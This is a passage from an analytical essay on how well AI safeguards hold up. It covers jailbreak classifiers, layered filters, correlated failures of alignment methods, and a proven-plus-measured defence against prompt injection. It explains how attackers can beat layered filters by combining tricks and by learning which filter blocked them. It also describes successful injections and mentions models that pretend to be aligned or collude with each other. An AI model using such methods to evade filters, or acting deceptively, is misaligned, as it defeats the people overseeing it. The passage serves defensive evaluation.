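Claude Fable 5 was back in use within about two weeks of Amazon's break, which would have met the one-month deadline in the example. But a new classifier that blocks the technique just over 99 percent of the time still lets some attempts through. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who needs one answer will get it after about 100 attempts on average. One who needs 60 answers must make about 6,000 attempts, and nearly all of them will set off the classifier, which gives the company many chances to suspend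 the attacker's accounts.

The 99 percent figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported, whereas reactor software had to pass a whole new test after a repair. Clymer and colleagues suggest a broader check on patching for cases where testers rarely find a jailbreak. The developer makes several edited versions of a jailbreak that testers found and gives each version to a different tester, to learn how much further each tester gets before patching stops them.

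Automation could make it practical to repeat a wide search after every patch. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bounty programme. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers that ran from April to September, and considered the goal met in October. This is Anthropic's own assessment, and it covers only biological weapons.

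### Do the layers fail together?

A developer can use several layers of safeguards, an approach known as defence in depth, so a break in one layer does not refute a claim about the whole system. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) still lists an October 2024 plan for four layers: limits on who gets access, classifiers that screen messages immediately, slower monitoring that examines them in more detail, and a rapid response to jailbreaks that get through.

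A single break does change a system's miss rate. Suppose two filters each miss 1 percent of harmful requests, independently of each other. Together they miss one in 10,000. If someone defeats the first filter completely, the system misses one in 100, a hundred times as many. It still catches most harmful requests, but a claim that it misses at most one in 1,000 is now false.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the second filter misses half of what the first one misses, the pair lets through one request in 200, which is 50 times as many as if their misses were independent. Filters trained on the same examples could easily overlap this way, just as separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

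Even independent filters leave gaps that an attacker can find. If a request has a million possible phrasings, about 100 will get past both filters. An attacker trying phrasings at random needs about 10,000 attempts to find one. But if the attacker can see which filter blocked each attempt, and can combine a trick that beats the first with one that beats the second, finding each trick may take only about 100 attempts. A developer can make this harder by not revealing which filter blocked a request.

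Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to methods for making AI systems behave as intended. If ten methods each failed 10 percent of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail at once in one case in ten billion. If the methods always failed together, all ten would fail in 10 percent of cases.

They compared seven methods with seven conditions that might make a method fail, such as a sudden jump in AI abilities, collusion between AI systems, or a model that learns early in training to pretend to be aligned. Training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one all take few extra resources with current models, but all three could fail under the same five conditions. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model applies what it learned in alignment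 training to new situations in a dangerous way.

Dung and Mai base these results on argument rather than experiments and call them highly exploratory. Some of the judgements are unsettled even within the paper, whose discussion treats early deception as a possible problem for five methods while its table marks four. Two methods that share a weakness won't necessarily fail in the same case, so the table cannot provide the correlation that the calculation needs.

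The analysis is more useful for choosing what to add. Suppose an existing method misses 10 percent of dangerous cases. If a second method misses 5 percent, all of which the first also misses, then both methods miss 5 percent. If the second method instead misses 20 percent, independently of the first, then both miss only 2 percent, although the second is much less reliable on its own. Dung and Mai suggest combining AI debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, with changes to a model's internal representations. In their table, these two methods share only one definite weakness.

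### One proof and one measured rate

A developer can also make a different kind of claim about each layer. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a defence against prompt injection that combines a proven boundary around a model's actions with a measured defence of its text.

The system ranks its inputs by source, with the operator's instructions highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. Ordinary code outside the model uses only these ranks to choose the task and decide whether any action may go ahead. Anything derived from several inputs takes the lowest rank among them, so summarizing a web page cannot raise the rank of a command on it. Shkolnikov checked 8,729 combinations of inputs by computer and found no violation, and a mathematical step extends the result to longer chains of inputs.

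This proof does not cover the text that the model writes. To protect that text, the model first removes commands from the less trusted material, then receives what remains with labels showing its source. On new test material, the share of attacks that failed rose from 27 to 94 percent. In one attack that still succeeded, the model was asked to summarise the relationship between two characters but followed the injected instruction and wrote a haiku.

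Shkolnikov then used another model to adapt attacks to the defence, with 30 scenarios for each family of attacks. In one family, the attacker rebuilt part of the defence for practice. In another, it saw only the system's answers. The defence held in 87 percent of scenarios in each of these families, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 70 to 95 percent. A third family combined attacks through several channels and never succeeded. No attack in any family set off an unauthorised action.

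If a web page triggered an unauthorised action while every input was correctly labelled, the first claim would be false. The proof or the code would contain an error, even though thousands of combinations had passed. If someone had mislabelled a hostile page as the operator's instructions, the proof would still be correct, because it assumes correct labels. The deployed system would nevertheless have failed, much like the smartcards whose encryption was sound in theory.

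Another failure would not refute the second claim. The defence held in 26 of 30 scenarios, or 87 percent. If it failed in one more scenario of the same kind, the rate would be 26 out of 31, or 84 percent, with an interval of about 67 to 93 percent. The original interval already included 84 percent.

This small adjustment is right only if the new failure resembles the ones in the test. Shkolnikov's attacker had a search budget of ten, while Nasr and colleagues' search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, so a more persistent attacker might well do better. If someone found a single text that worked in almost every scenario, counting it as the 31st result would be a mistake. Anyone could copy it, so the 87 percent would no longer describe the attacks the system was likely to face.
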